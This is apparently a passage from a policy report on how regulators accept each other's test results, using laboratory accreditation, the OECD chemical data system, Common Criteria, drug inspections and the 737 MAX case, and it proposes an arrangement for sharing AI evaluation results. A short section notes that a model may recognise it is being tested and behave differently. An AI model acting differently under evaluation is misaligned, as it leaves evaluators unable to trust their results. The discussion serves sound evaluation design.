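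Other evidence suggests that the model and the computing power mattered a lot. The December preview of o3 scored 76% on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles with limited computing power and 88% with much more. The released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. The tester was the same, so it can't explain the drop. However, the preview had trained on 75% of that benchmark's public training puzzles, which may also have contributed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results included a lower FrontierMath score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by announcing both numbers with their settings.

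A smaller model, o3-mini, produced a similar gap. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods. Nobody has published the swaps that would show how much each cause contributed to either gap.

### Reporting a disagreement that remains

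Averaging o3's two scores gives 17.5%, which describes neither the preview with heavy computing power nor the product that customers could buy. A university choosing a product in April 2025 needed the 10% score. The 25% score was the one needed by a government that wanted to know what AI could do for someone willing to spend heavily.

An unexplained gap between two evaluators' scores is still worth publishing, because a reader who sees only one score may have no reason to doubt it. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI published the discrepancy and said it suspected different settings, but it could not trace the cause because evaluators often don't disclose their prompts.

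An evaluator can make such a report more useful by naming the causes it has ruled out, the differences it knows about but hasn't measured, and the run that would settle the matter. For V4 on SWE-bench Verified, it could write:

DeepSeek reports a score of 80.6% for V4, while CAISI reports 74%. Both get 90% on GPQA Diamond, so a major fault in how the model was served is unlikely. The two evaluations used different harnesses and budgets, and nobody has measured how much either difference affects the score. Running V4 in both harnesses, at both budgets, would measure this.

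*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run both the developer's preferred harness and a standard one, then publish both scores. This would provide part of this information from the start.

Until someone does the missing run, the ministry should work out what it would do under each score. If it would warn hospitals at 38% as well as at 62%, it can issue the warning and leave the institutes to find the cause. If only the higher score would justify a warning, the ministry should treat that score as possible unless the logs show that it came from a fault, because an attacker could also use institute A's harness and budget.

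## How laboratories and regulators came to accept each other's results

Food laboratories, drug inspectors and aviation authorities have relied on one another's results for decades. They usually agree in advance which results to accept and how to check the institutions that issue them. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it can spread one institution's mistake to the others, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

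### The chain behind a laboratory report

Suppose a food authority receives a report from a foreign laboratory stating that a shipment of turmeric contains 1.4 milligrams of lead per kilogram, plus or minus 0.2. The authority can accept the report even though nobody there has visited the laboratory, because other institutions have checked the laboratory, and still others have checked those institutions.

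The laboratory follows ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires competent staff, suitable equipment, impartiality, and records good enough for someone else to repeat the work. The laboratory must also show that its method suits the material it tests and estimate the uncertainty of its results. The standard can apply to tests of concrete as well as turmeric because it does not prescribe a way to measure lead.

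A national accreditation body then sends assessors, who read the laboratory's records and watch its staff at work. If they are satisfied, the body accredits the laboratory for a list of named tests, called its scope. One entry might be "lead in spices, by mass spectrometry". The same laboratory may also test spices for pesticides without being accredited to do so, so the food authority should check that the scope includes the test, not just that the report carries a logo. The assessors never saw the turmeric, so accreditation is only indirect evidence about this shipment.

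The laboratory's measurements must be traceable, meaning that an unbroken series of calibrations connects its instruments to national or international standards, with a known uncertainty at each step. In an invented example, the lead solution used for calibration contributes an uncertainty of 2%, the laboratory's balance 0.1%, and dissolving the turmeric in acid 6%. Together they give √(2² + 0.1² + 6²), or about 6.3%. Doubling this for a 95% range gives about 0.18 milligrams, which the laboratory rounds to 0.2. Even a perfect solution and a perfect balance would only lower the combined uncertainty from 6.3% to 6%. Laboratories need traceability to compare their results, but it can't show that the staff dissolved the turmeric properly.

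Proficiency tests check whether a laboratory's measurements are accurate. To test measurements of lead in turmeric, for example, an organiser prepares a large batch, checks that the lead is evenly spread, and posts portions to perhaps 40 laboratories. Each measures its portion and reports back without seeing the others' results. The organiser compares every result with a reference value, using the E<sub>n</sub> score or a similar measure, and a laboratory that is too far off has to find out why. This can expose a laboratory that keeps perfect records but always measures 20% too low. These tests matter because laboratories that follow the same written procedure can still get widely different results, as the silver particle study showed.

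In most proficiency tests, laboratories know which sample is the test and may take extra care with it. In a study published in 1985, the US Centers for Disease Control mixed disguised urine samples into the routine work of 13 drug-testing laboratories. Many did much worse on these than on samples they knew were tests. Disguised samples are better evidence of everyday work, but they cost more and are harder to arrange.

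Accreditation bodies also check each other. Experts from other countries' bodies visit an accreditation body and watch its assessors assess a laboratory. A body that passes this peer evaluation can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. Regional groups of accreditation bodies organise much of this work. *International recognition*, by IAAC, the group for the Americas, explains that each regional group must itself pass an evaluation before its members' recognition counts worldwide.

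The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories for a quarter of a century. A sister organisation, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), covered bodies that certify products, management systems and people. ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* dates both organisations' arrangements to 2000 and their vote to merge to 2019. The merged organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, became fully operational on 1 January 2026, according to NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026). Its single arrangement covers the scopes of the previous two. UKAS, the British accreditation body, says that existing accreditations remain valid and that laboratories should keep using the old marks during the transition, so an ILAC mark does not by itself mean that a report is out of date.

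UKAS's summary of the principle, "accredited once, accepted everywhere", is a little too strong, because the arrangement binds the accreditation bodies that sign it but not governments. A food authority may still insist on a domestic test before admitting imported turmeric, unless its own law or a treaty prevents this.

### Accepting data without accepting the decision

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a system for chemical safety data that binds governments. The system grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when US inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had fabricated results in studies that regulators had used to judge whether chemicals were safe.

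In 1981, the OECD's members decided that data from a chemical safety test in one member country "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment", as quoted by Concawe, the European oil industry's research body. This system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, applies only if the laboratory used the OECD's test guidelines and followed its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. Several non-member countries have also joined and must accept such data too, according to StrategicRISK.

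Each of the roughly 150 test guidelines specifies how to do a particular test. For example, the guideline for feeding a chemical to rats for 90 days calls for at least three dose groups and a control group, each with ten males and ten females. A country that repeated the study would need at least 80 more rats.

Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory organises and records a study. One named person is responsible for the whole study and approves a written plan before it begins. Quality assurance staff who are not involved in the study check the work, and the laboratory archives the raw data. A badly designed experiment can still follow all these rules, so the system also needs the guidelines.

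Government inspectors visit the laboratories and audit some finished studies, tracing figures in the report back to the original records. If Industrial Bio-Test's clients or regulators had done this routinely, they would have discovered that some of the reported animals and measurements did not exist. Teams from other countries evaluate the inspection programmes.

The duty to accept covers only the data, and each government still decides how much risk to allow. Suppose a rat study finds no harm at 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day. One country might divide this by 100 to allow for differences between rats and people and between one person and another, giving a limit of 0.1 milligrams. A more cautious country might divide by 300 and get 0.033. If people typically consume 0.05 milligrams, that intake is within the first country's limit but above the second's, although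 both accepted the same study. Real decisions differ too. The EU withdrew the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because of groundwater contamination, and American farmers were still using it 20 years later.

This division of labour probably explains much of why the system has lasted. Governments that disagree about how cautious to be can still use the same rat study, even though they could not easily accept each other's decisions based on it.

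OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* breaks this down as €317.87 million in savings minus €8.835 million in costs, or about €36 saved for every euro spent. The OECD's previous estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was €177 million. The work also spares 32,702 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals.

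The €309 million covers the OECD's entire environment, health and safety programme, including shared assessments and common document formats, though people often quote it as the saving from Mutual Acceptance of Data alone. Concawe attributes a smaller and older figure, at least €150 million a year, to avoiding duplicate tests. Both figures depend on how many tests countries would have repeated without the system, which nobody can observe. The OECD was also judging its own programme, partly from surveys of governments and companies, so its estimate is best read only as a sign that the savings far exceed the costs.

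### Why Common Criteria members accept less than they did

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The vendor writes or adopts a description of what the product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory checks the product against that description. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

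The certificate often states an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL 1 to EAL 7, which indicates how closely the laboratory examined the product. At EAL 2, the evaluators study the basic design, test the product and look for weaknesses that an attacker with limited skill could exploit. At EAL 4, they also examine some of the source code and assume a somewhat stronger attacker.

A higher level does not mean a more secure product. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL 4 certificate in 2002, but the requirements it was evaluated against assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. A government planning to connect it to the open internet could have accepted every finding and still learned little about the risk of doing so.

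Under an arrangement from 2000, members recognised each other's certificates up to Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 4, but in 2014 they replaced it with a narrower one. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, explains that recognition now covers certificates based on a collaborative protection profile and certificates up to EAL 2, optionally with a check on how the vendor fixes flaws. The members did not cancel the certificates they had already recognised.

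A collaborative protection profile is a shared set of security requirements for one type of product, such as network equipment, with supporting documents that describe how laboratories should test those products. According to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, international groups of vendors, laboratories, member governments and academics write these documents openly.

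The members narrowed recognition because they wanted evaluations that were comparable and reproducible, and that finished before the product was obsolete. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's own judgement. Two laboratories could both examine a firewall at EAL 4, choose different parts of the code and try different attacks, and issue certificates that looked the same. A shared profile settles some of those choices in advance. Outside such profiles, the members kept recognition only for shallower evaluations, which left laboratories less room to differ.

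Some vendors lost out because, although a company can still get an EAL 4 certificate, other members no longer have to accept the part of the evaluation above EAL 2. Some European countries continued to recognise higher levels under a separate agreement, including the highest ones for smart cards and similar devices. Their laboratories had worked together for years on how to attack such products and how to rate the attacks. This suggests that a lack of shared methods limited recognition in the larger group more than the depth of the evaluation did.

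Members of the arrangement can accept certificates without issuing any. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) announced that Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant. It accepts other members' certificates but issues none for them to recognise, so they don't have to judge whether Cypriot evaluators are competent. The encyclopedia article *IEC 15408* records concerns that the arrangement has no permanently staffed body to monitor compliance and little control over how vendors make a product once it has a certificate.

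### Nineteen years to share drug inspections

European and US inspectors both used to visit factories that made medicines for the two markets. They checked good manufacturing practice, which includes cleanliness, records and the control of ingredients. In 1998, the EU and the US signed an agreement to recognise each other's tests and inspections in six sectors, including medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says the annex on medicines was "never fully implemented".

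*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) found that only two of the six sector annexes were in operation, those on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another). These two covered about a fifth of the trade that the two sides had expected. The annexes on medicines, medical devices and electrical goods did not work, and the one on recreational boats had not operated since 2006.

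Medicines were difficult because each side first had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were as good as its own. This was much harder for the Americans because the FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 countries, while the EU had only one agency to assess, according to PharmTech. The original annex allowed three years for these assessments, but the two sides did not finish.

The FDA and European regulators made more progress once the FDA could watch the Europeans check one another. The EU has a programme in which inspectors from two countries audit the inspectorate of a third. The FDA began observing these audits in May 2014, starting with one of Sweden's inspectorate by British and Norwegian auditors. By March 2017 it had observed 13 more, according to RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals. An observer learns about the inspectorate being audited and how strict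 the auditors are. The two sides also inspected factories together.

In June 2017, the European Commission confirmed that the FDA had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect to an equivalent standard. The FDA had to accept at least eight European countries before the new annex could take effect. CHEManager's *EU and US Mutual Recognition Pact Begins* lists them as Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the UK. Recognition of inspections began on 1 November 2017, and the FDA added the remaining countries one by one, ending with Slovakia in July 2019.

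Each side can now use the other's inspection reports for factories on the other's territory. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that either side would need to inspect those factories itself only in exceptional circumstances. Inspectors who would have gone to France can instead visit a factory in a country with no such agreement. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine.

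Recognition still applies only to a particular authority and type of product. The US and EU added veterinary medicines to their agreement in 2023, and the FDA assessed the veterinary inspectorates separately. The FDA has accepted the authorities of all 27 EU countries for human medicines but only 18 for veterinary ones, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

The observed audits helped the second attempt succeed because they dealt directly with the problem that had stopped the first. It also helped that a US law of 2012 had given the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections, and that drug production had spread to more countries, which made inspectors' time more valuable.

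### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner's design needs approval from the authorities wherever it flies. The authority in the manufacturer's country does the main examination, and others "validate" its approval with a more limited review. For Boeing aircraft, the main examiner is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the 737 MAX under an agreement with the US in force since May 2011. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that the agreement had led EASA to get less and less involved in FAA-approved projects, according to AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021).

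EASA checked parts of the 737 MAX's design itself rather than relying entirely on the American certificate. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency's staff concentrated on the main new features that others had pointed out to them, new compliance problems, and differences between European and American rules. They looked closely at the new engines, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled spoilers on the wings.

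They did not look closely at MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving its horizontal tail. MCAS acted on data from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. According to EASA's report, nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as new or critical.

The FAA did not understand it well either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) was the work of an international panel that the FAA set up after the crashes, with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities as well as the FAA. The panel found that:

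- the FAA had delegated a high percentage of approvals on the project to Boeing employees authorised to act for it, some of whom reportedly faced undue pressure;
- Boeing had changed MCAS from a relatively mild system into a much more aggressive one without updating some of the certification documents;
- the documents never presented MCAS as one complete function, so it was hard to assess;
- someone decided to remove MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, leaving the FAA board that judges training needs not fully aware of it.

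Indonesian accident investigators also reported that Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation as a "major" failure, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", which permitted a less rigorous analysis. Boeing's early judgement thus helped determine how closely anyone examined MCAS. The FAA and EASA had both approved the aircraft, but their approvals gave little independent assurance about MCAS.

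The panel wrote that the amount of delegation, a practice most aviation authorities use, need not compromise safety if oversight is adequate. In this case, it found that too few FAA specialists worked on the project and that some had limited experience of key technical aspects. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes a blunter finding by the committee's majority staff of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

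On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the tail moved by itself. EASA endorsed and published the directive the same day. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

This time other authorities acted before the FAA. China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft on 11 March, while the FAA was telling operators about its review of planned changes to MCAS. EASA suspended flights in Europe on 12 March, citing technical evidence that the two crashes had similar causes. Canada and the US followed on 13 March.

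### What EASA found and changed

On 1 April 2019, EASA told the FAA that it would do its own review of the 737 MAX's design, including parts of the flight controls unrelated to MCAS. The review took more than 20 months. EASA's pilots flew the aircraft and simulated failures, and some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA found that a fault in one bundle of wires could move the tail without a command, and that the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings gave pilots too much to do. It required changes to both before the aircraft could return to service. It also banned one type of precision approach for the aircraft in Europe, because Boeing had not tested it with the relevant sensor failures and EASA's own tests were not good enough to support it.

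EASA had both wiring rules and unreliable airspeed on its list of topics during the original validation. A second authority can therefore examine the right subject and still miss a fault, and EASA might not have caught the MCAS problem even if someone had flagged it. The later review was much deeper, and the crashes had shown EASA where to start.

When EASA cleared the Boeing 737 Max in January 2021, its executive director, Patrick Ky, said that the agency's staff had tested the aircraft themselves, in the air and in simulators, and "did not rely on others to do this for us" (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021). A note in EASA's report gives one exception. For one type of failure, the agency relied partly on tests by other authorities because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. EASA promised to finish that work later.

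Ky also announced that EASA had stopped the trend towards less involvement and would itself examine safety-critical systems in new American, Canadian and Brazilian aircraft. Its human factors specialists would join projects as early as possible. In 2024, his successor, Florian Guillermet, proposed that the FAA observe EASA's audits, including those of Airbus aircraft, in the hope that EASA could observe the FAA's audits of Boeing. The two agencies would not audit jointly, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA to allow FAA to observe its plane audits* (2024).

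The FAA also changed its approach. When it certified the smallest version of the aircraft, the 737 MAX 7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It certified the largest version, the MAX 10, in October (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). EASA had made the MAX 10 the deadline for an improvement to the sensor system, which Boeing had agreed to build into that version and then fit to older aircraft.

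The authorities kept mutual recognition throughout and updated the procedures under their agreement in 2023 and 2025. It took them about seven years to reach the point where Guillermet, in a March 2026 interview with Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters, described EASA and the FAA as "trustful partners". He said EASA had no indication that the FAA was failing to do its work.

### Which conditions recur

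| Arrangement | What partners accept | What each still decides | How they check the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accreditation | Results of named tests | Whether the product is acceptable | Assessment visits, peer evaluation and proficiency tests |
| OECD data | Data from agreed safety tests | How much risk to allow | Government inspections and audits of studies |
| Common Criteria | Certificates up to EAL 2 or against a shared profile | Whether the product suits its use | Members' reviews of one another's certification bodies |
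| Drug inspections | Findings about factories | Whether to approve the medicine | Observed audits and joint inspections |
| 737 MAX, before 2019 | Most of the FAA's design approval | Whether to validate the aircraft | Review of selected features, mainly those flagged as new |

All five arrangements limit what the partners accept, which is typical. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, argue that mutual recognition is always conditional and depends on a contested judgement about which differences between countries are acceptable. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases in which countries generally accept goods made to each other's rules: the EU, and Australia with New Zealand. Both depend on unusually deep economic integration. In the other agreements they studied, a foreign body typically tests a product against the importing country's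 requirements, and the importing country keeps its own safety goals.

In the first four arrangements, someone also examines the issuer's work directly. An auditor can trace a toxicology result to the raw data, and a proficiency test can reveal a laboratory's errors even when its own account of its work shows none. EASA's validation of the 737 MAX had a weaker safeguard, because the agency chose what to examine partly based on what others had pointed out. If it had also picked a few ordinary-looking systems at random, it might have examined MCAS, though it could still have missed the danger.

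The partners usually keep the right to act alone. EASA could ground an aircraft that the FAA still allowed to fly, and the FDA can inspect a European factory in exceptional circumstances. This right is most useful to a partner that still has its own experts. EASA could carry out a 20-month review because it employed test pilots and engineers. An authority that had handed all its work to the FAA could not have done the same.

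### Which conditions differ

The arrangements differ in how much the partners must agree on beforehand. OECD members share detailed test methods. American and European drug inspectors work under different laws, but each side judged the other's system comparable. Aviation authorities can examine the differences between their rules during validation. Shared methods seem to matter most when results depend heavily on the examiner's judgement, as in the deeper Common Criteria evaluations.

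The arrangements also differ in legal force. OECD members must accept qualifying data, while the laboratory accreditation arrangement leaves governments free to refuse a report. The 1998 agreement was legally binding, but only two of its six annexes succeeded. The same two parties signed all six at the same time, so differences between the sectors must explain the result. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that recognition is most common for telecommunications and electronic equipment, where products have to work together and delays disrupt international supply chains. Companies in those sectors therefore had a strong reason to keep the arrangement going.

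Political pressure is a particular risk where recognition affects valuable exports. In January 2026, President Trump threatened to withdraw US certification from Canadian business jets unless Canada approved several American models. Guillermet would not comment on the dispute but said that certification "has to remain a technical job". If a government can grant or withdraw recognition to win a trade dispute, recognition offers less assurance that an aircraft is safe, because the decision to certify it might depend partly on trade bargaining.

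These five cases are among the best documented, so they may make mutual recognition look more successful than it is. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 agreements but found that governments rarely report how the agreements work in practice. The drug inspection annex would have counted as a success in 1998 if judged only by its signatures.

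## What an arrangement for AI evaluations would need

Governments accept each other's rat studies and factory inspections, but none appears to have promised to accept another's AI evaluations. So far they have a network that shares methods, some experience of joint testing, and a few laws that require evaluations.

### The network and its guidance

In November 2024, the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) set out its aims in a *Mission Statement*. The *Mission Statement* mentions joint tests and sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves each member free to share nothing.

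Since then, the members have worked mainly on methods. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The members agreed on eight points, including that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, estimate its uncertainty and consider different languages. Five questions stayed open:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm;
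- what evaluators with little money or time should do first;
- how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it;
- what information to share;
- how flexible a report template should be.

The last two are the most serious obstacles to institutes relying on one another's results. Institutes can't exchange results routinely until they agree on what a result has to contain.

The Network's July 2026 guidance covers existing automated tests. It excludes tests of safeguards, tendencies and agents, as well as uplift studies. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although the Network's members had planned in 2024 to develop shared approaches to this. The payroll task and "The Last Ones" are both agent tests, so a health ministry worried about cyberattacks has no agreed guidance written for the evaluations it needs most. Many of the practices still apply to agents, and AISI's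 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round of work.

The members don't all want the same things from the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aim as promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is not a member, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If the members accepted one another's results on those models, no Chinese evaluator would have taken part in the testing.

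### Joint tests and other attempts at agreement

In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published joint results from pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They ran separate but complementary tests. This is a useful precedent for dividing up the work on an unreleased model, but it is weaker evidence that the two institutes would have got the same score on the same test, the question examined in the Llama pilot with Singapore.

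Access to unreleased models also depends on politics. In 2026, the US government asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the US had withdrawn the request. A bank that relied on AISI's early results could have lost access to them and regained it within weeks, even though the quality of AISI's work had not changed.

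Outside government, four groups of stakeholders in a project called Evals-Consensus agreed on 27 practices using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, and that individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it.

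The exercise seems to have drawn on a systematic review by Reuel and colleagues, who warn that it relied on highly cited work and may under-represent newer or marginal views. The Delphi method also encourages participants to agree. The 27 practices are therefore probably a sound minimum, but evaluators who follow all of them could still disagree about the hard cases.

Developers want shared standards too. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria for assessing AI systems. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI hopes for "more reusable evidence" and for national institutions that "recognize trusted evidence". Shared standards may be a good idea, but developers also have a self-interest in them, because they would rather go through one test than ten. That is a reason not to let developers write the criteria alone.

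### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures under Articles 91 to 93. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. None of these articles requires it to accept a result from AISI or CAISI.

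Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice. According to the Network's guidance, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". In the payroll task, a stray file containing the flag would undermine internal validity, because the score would no longer measure the model's ability to attack the network. External validity would fail if the imitation company did not resemble a real one.

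The same appendix requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the developer searched early and still could not find a suitable evaluator, or the new model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that has already been through a full risk assessment. The second exception lets a developer apply a conclusion about one model to another, but it does not let one institution rely on another's conclusion.

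Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to do this. A state law can't make a regulator in London or Brussels accept the audit, and a yearly audit can easily describe a model that the developer has since replaced. California's SB 53 comes closer to recognition because the state may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, but this provision doesn't cover test results. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices may still matter elsewhere.

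The federal government also has a voluntary testing framework, but Wang reported in August that the White House had not said when companies would start using it. Until the framework is disclosed, another government can't judge whether a test under it is equivalent to its own.

### Where the laboratory model breaks down

Much of the laboratory model would work for AI with little change. An accreditation body could check an institute's staff, impartiality and record keeping, and list the tests it is competent to run. The difficulties concern what is being tested and what a score means.

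**AI evaluations have no stable reference object.** A laboratory that measures lead can calibrate its instrument with a solution whose lead content another institution has certified, but nobody can certify how much hacking ability a model has.

The best substitute is a frozen open-weight model. Every institute can download the same file and check its hash to confirm that the copies are identical, whereas an organiser can't guarantee that 40 portions of turmeric are identical. Because the weights are fixed, new tasks will test the model fairly for years, as long as it has no internet access. It will become less relevant sooner than that, because an institute that gets the best out of a two-year-old model may not know how to do so with a new one.

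The harder problem is choosing the reference value, the score that counts as correct. It should be the best score that someone has confirmed from the logs, and it should rise whenever an institute beats it. When organisers of a proficiency test have no certified value, they often use the typical result among the participants, but this would be a mistake for elicitation. Suppose nine institutes get scores between 38% and 44% from the frozen model and a tenth gets 62%. If the tenth institute's logs show genuine successes, it is the only one that came close to finding what the model can do.

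**The model may notice the test.** A model may behave differently when tested than when in use, unlike a sample of turmeric, which behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a warehouse. The Network concedes that measuring a model's unspoken awareness of being tested remains an open line of research. Staff at drug-testing laboratories used to take more care with samples they knew were tests, and organisers solved this by disguising the samples. Evaluators can try to disguise tests from a model too, but they have no reliable way to confirm that they succeeded. For now, the safest response is to exclude alignment results that show no problems from any duty to accept another evaluator's results.

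**Scores depend on effort.** A competent institute often finds more ability in a model by trying harder, whereas a competent laboratory testing for lead doesn't find more lead that way. Common Criteria had a similar problem, and its members responded by recognising only shallower evaluations and those with a shared profile. AI evaluators could instead report the effort with the result. One institute could then accept another's finding that a model failed to carry out an attack in all 30 attempts, with a named harness and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It would not have to accept the conclusion that the model can't carry out the attack.

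**Methods age within months.** The OECD's guideline for feeding a chemical to rats for 90 days can stay in use for decades. But *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes an analysis of 60 language model benchmarks that found half were saturated, meaning they no longer distinguished the best models from each other. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the test set private gave no robust protection against saturation.

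Recognition can be short-lived. Members could also recognise an institute's procedures for building and checking tests, without approving each test separately. Accreditation bodies already do something like this when they grant a laboratory a flexible scope, which lets it adapt its methods without a fresh assessment each time. But assessors then have to judge how well the staff design tests, which is harder than checking whether they followed a written method.

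### A limited arrangement

Several publications propose parts of an arrangement. *Safer together*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that the Network's members recognise one another's safety evaluations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) proposes that the EU AI Office and AISI align how they set and measure risk thresholds, with the goal of "mutual risk measurement recognition". IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* recommends tiers of membership, in which core members have an established institute.

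One agreement among all members would be simpler than separate bilateral agreements, since ten members would need 45 of them to cover every pair. The table lists terms a first agreement could contain and the source of each.

| Term | What members would agree | Proposal or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Accept capability results first, starting with cyber | Inference, from the gaps in the Network's guidance and the history of Common Criteria |
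| Data only | Accept results but make their own risk judgements | Inference, from the OECD system for chemical data |
| Comparison rounds | Test the same frozen model regularly | Joint testing is an aim of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes; the design below is inference |
| Expiry | Let reassuring results lapse when the checkpoint changes | Brundage and colleagues propose that audits lapse when their assumptions fail; the rest is inference |
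| Right to retest | Allow any member to repeat any result | Inference, from aviation and drug inspections |
| Membership | Let some members use results without issuing any | IAPS proposes tiers; this particular tier is inference, from Common Criteria |

Accepting a result would mean that a member treats a qualifying foreign result as it treats its own, and does not ask the developer for another test merely because the first took place abroad. Members could accept a successful attack from any institute that shares the log. They would accept a failed attack only if the result came with its harness and budget, and only from an institute that had come close to the reference value in a recent comparison round. Members could exchange alignment and safeguard results but would not have to accept them.

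Cyber is a practical place to start because AISI and CAISI already test and publish together in that field. Biology would be harder. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on biology evaluations that will not exchange benchmark content, evaluation data or source code. Under that rule, members could compare methods but could hardly check a particular score. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. An agreement would need a list like that for each field.

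An arrangement for AI evaluations would need to separate data from judgement. As with chemicals, two governments could accept the same result and still disagree about whether the danger is large enough to restrict the model. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats safety thresholds as standards that reflect the values of like-minded countries and how much risk they will accept, so the Network's members should not expect everyone to share their thresholds.

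The line between data and judgement is less clear for AI than for rat studies. Martino Lena points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Government institutes make the same choices. Each result should therefore come with a short list of these choices, including why the institute stopped testing and which runs it excluded. A relying member could then accept the logs but still disagree with the decision to stop at 50 million tokens.

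In a comparison round, held every six months, one member would write 100 new cyber tasks, provide some practice tasks for tuning, and choose a frozen open-weight model. Each institute would test the model on the 100 tasks twice, first with a common harness and budget and then with its own best methods. The first test would catch faults such as Singapore's parsing error in the Llama pilot. The second would show how well the institute elicits the model's capabilities.

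If an institute makes five attempts at each task, the standard error from run-to-run chance is at most

√(0.25 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

All the institutes use the same tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks doesn't affect the comparison between them. For any two institutes, a gap of more than about six points in the first test is unlikely to be due to chance. But ten institutes make 45 pairs, and about two pairs could show a gap that large by chance alone. The organiser should use large gaps to decide whose logs to read first, and not fail an institute on its score alone.

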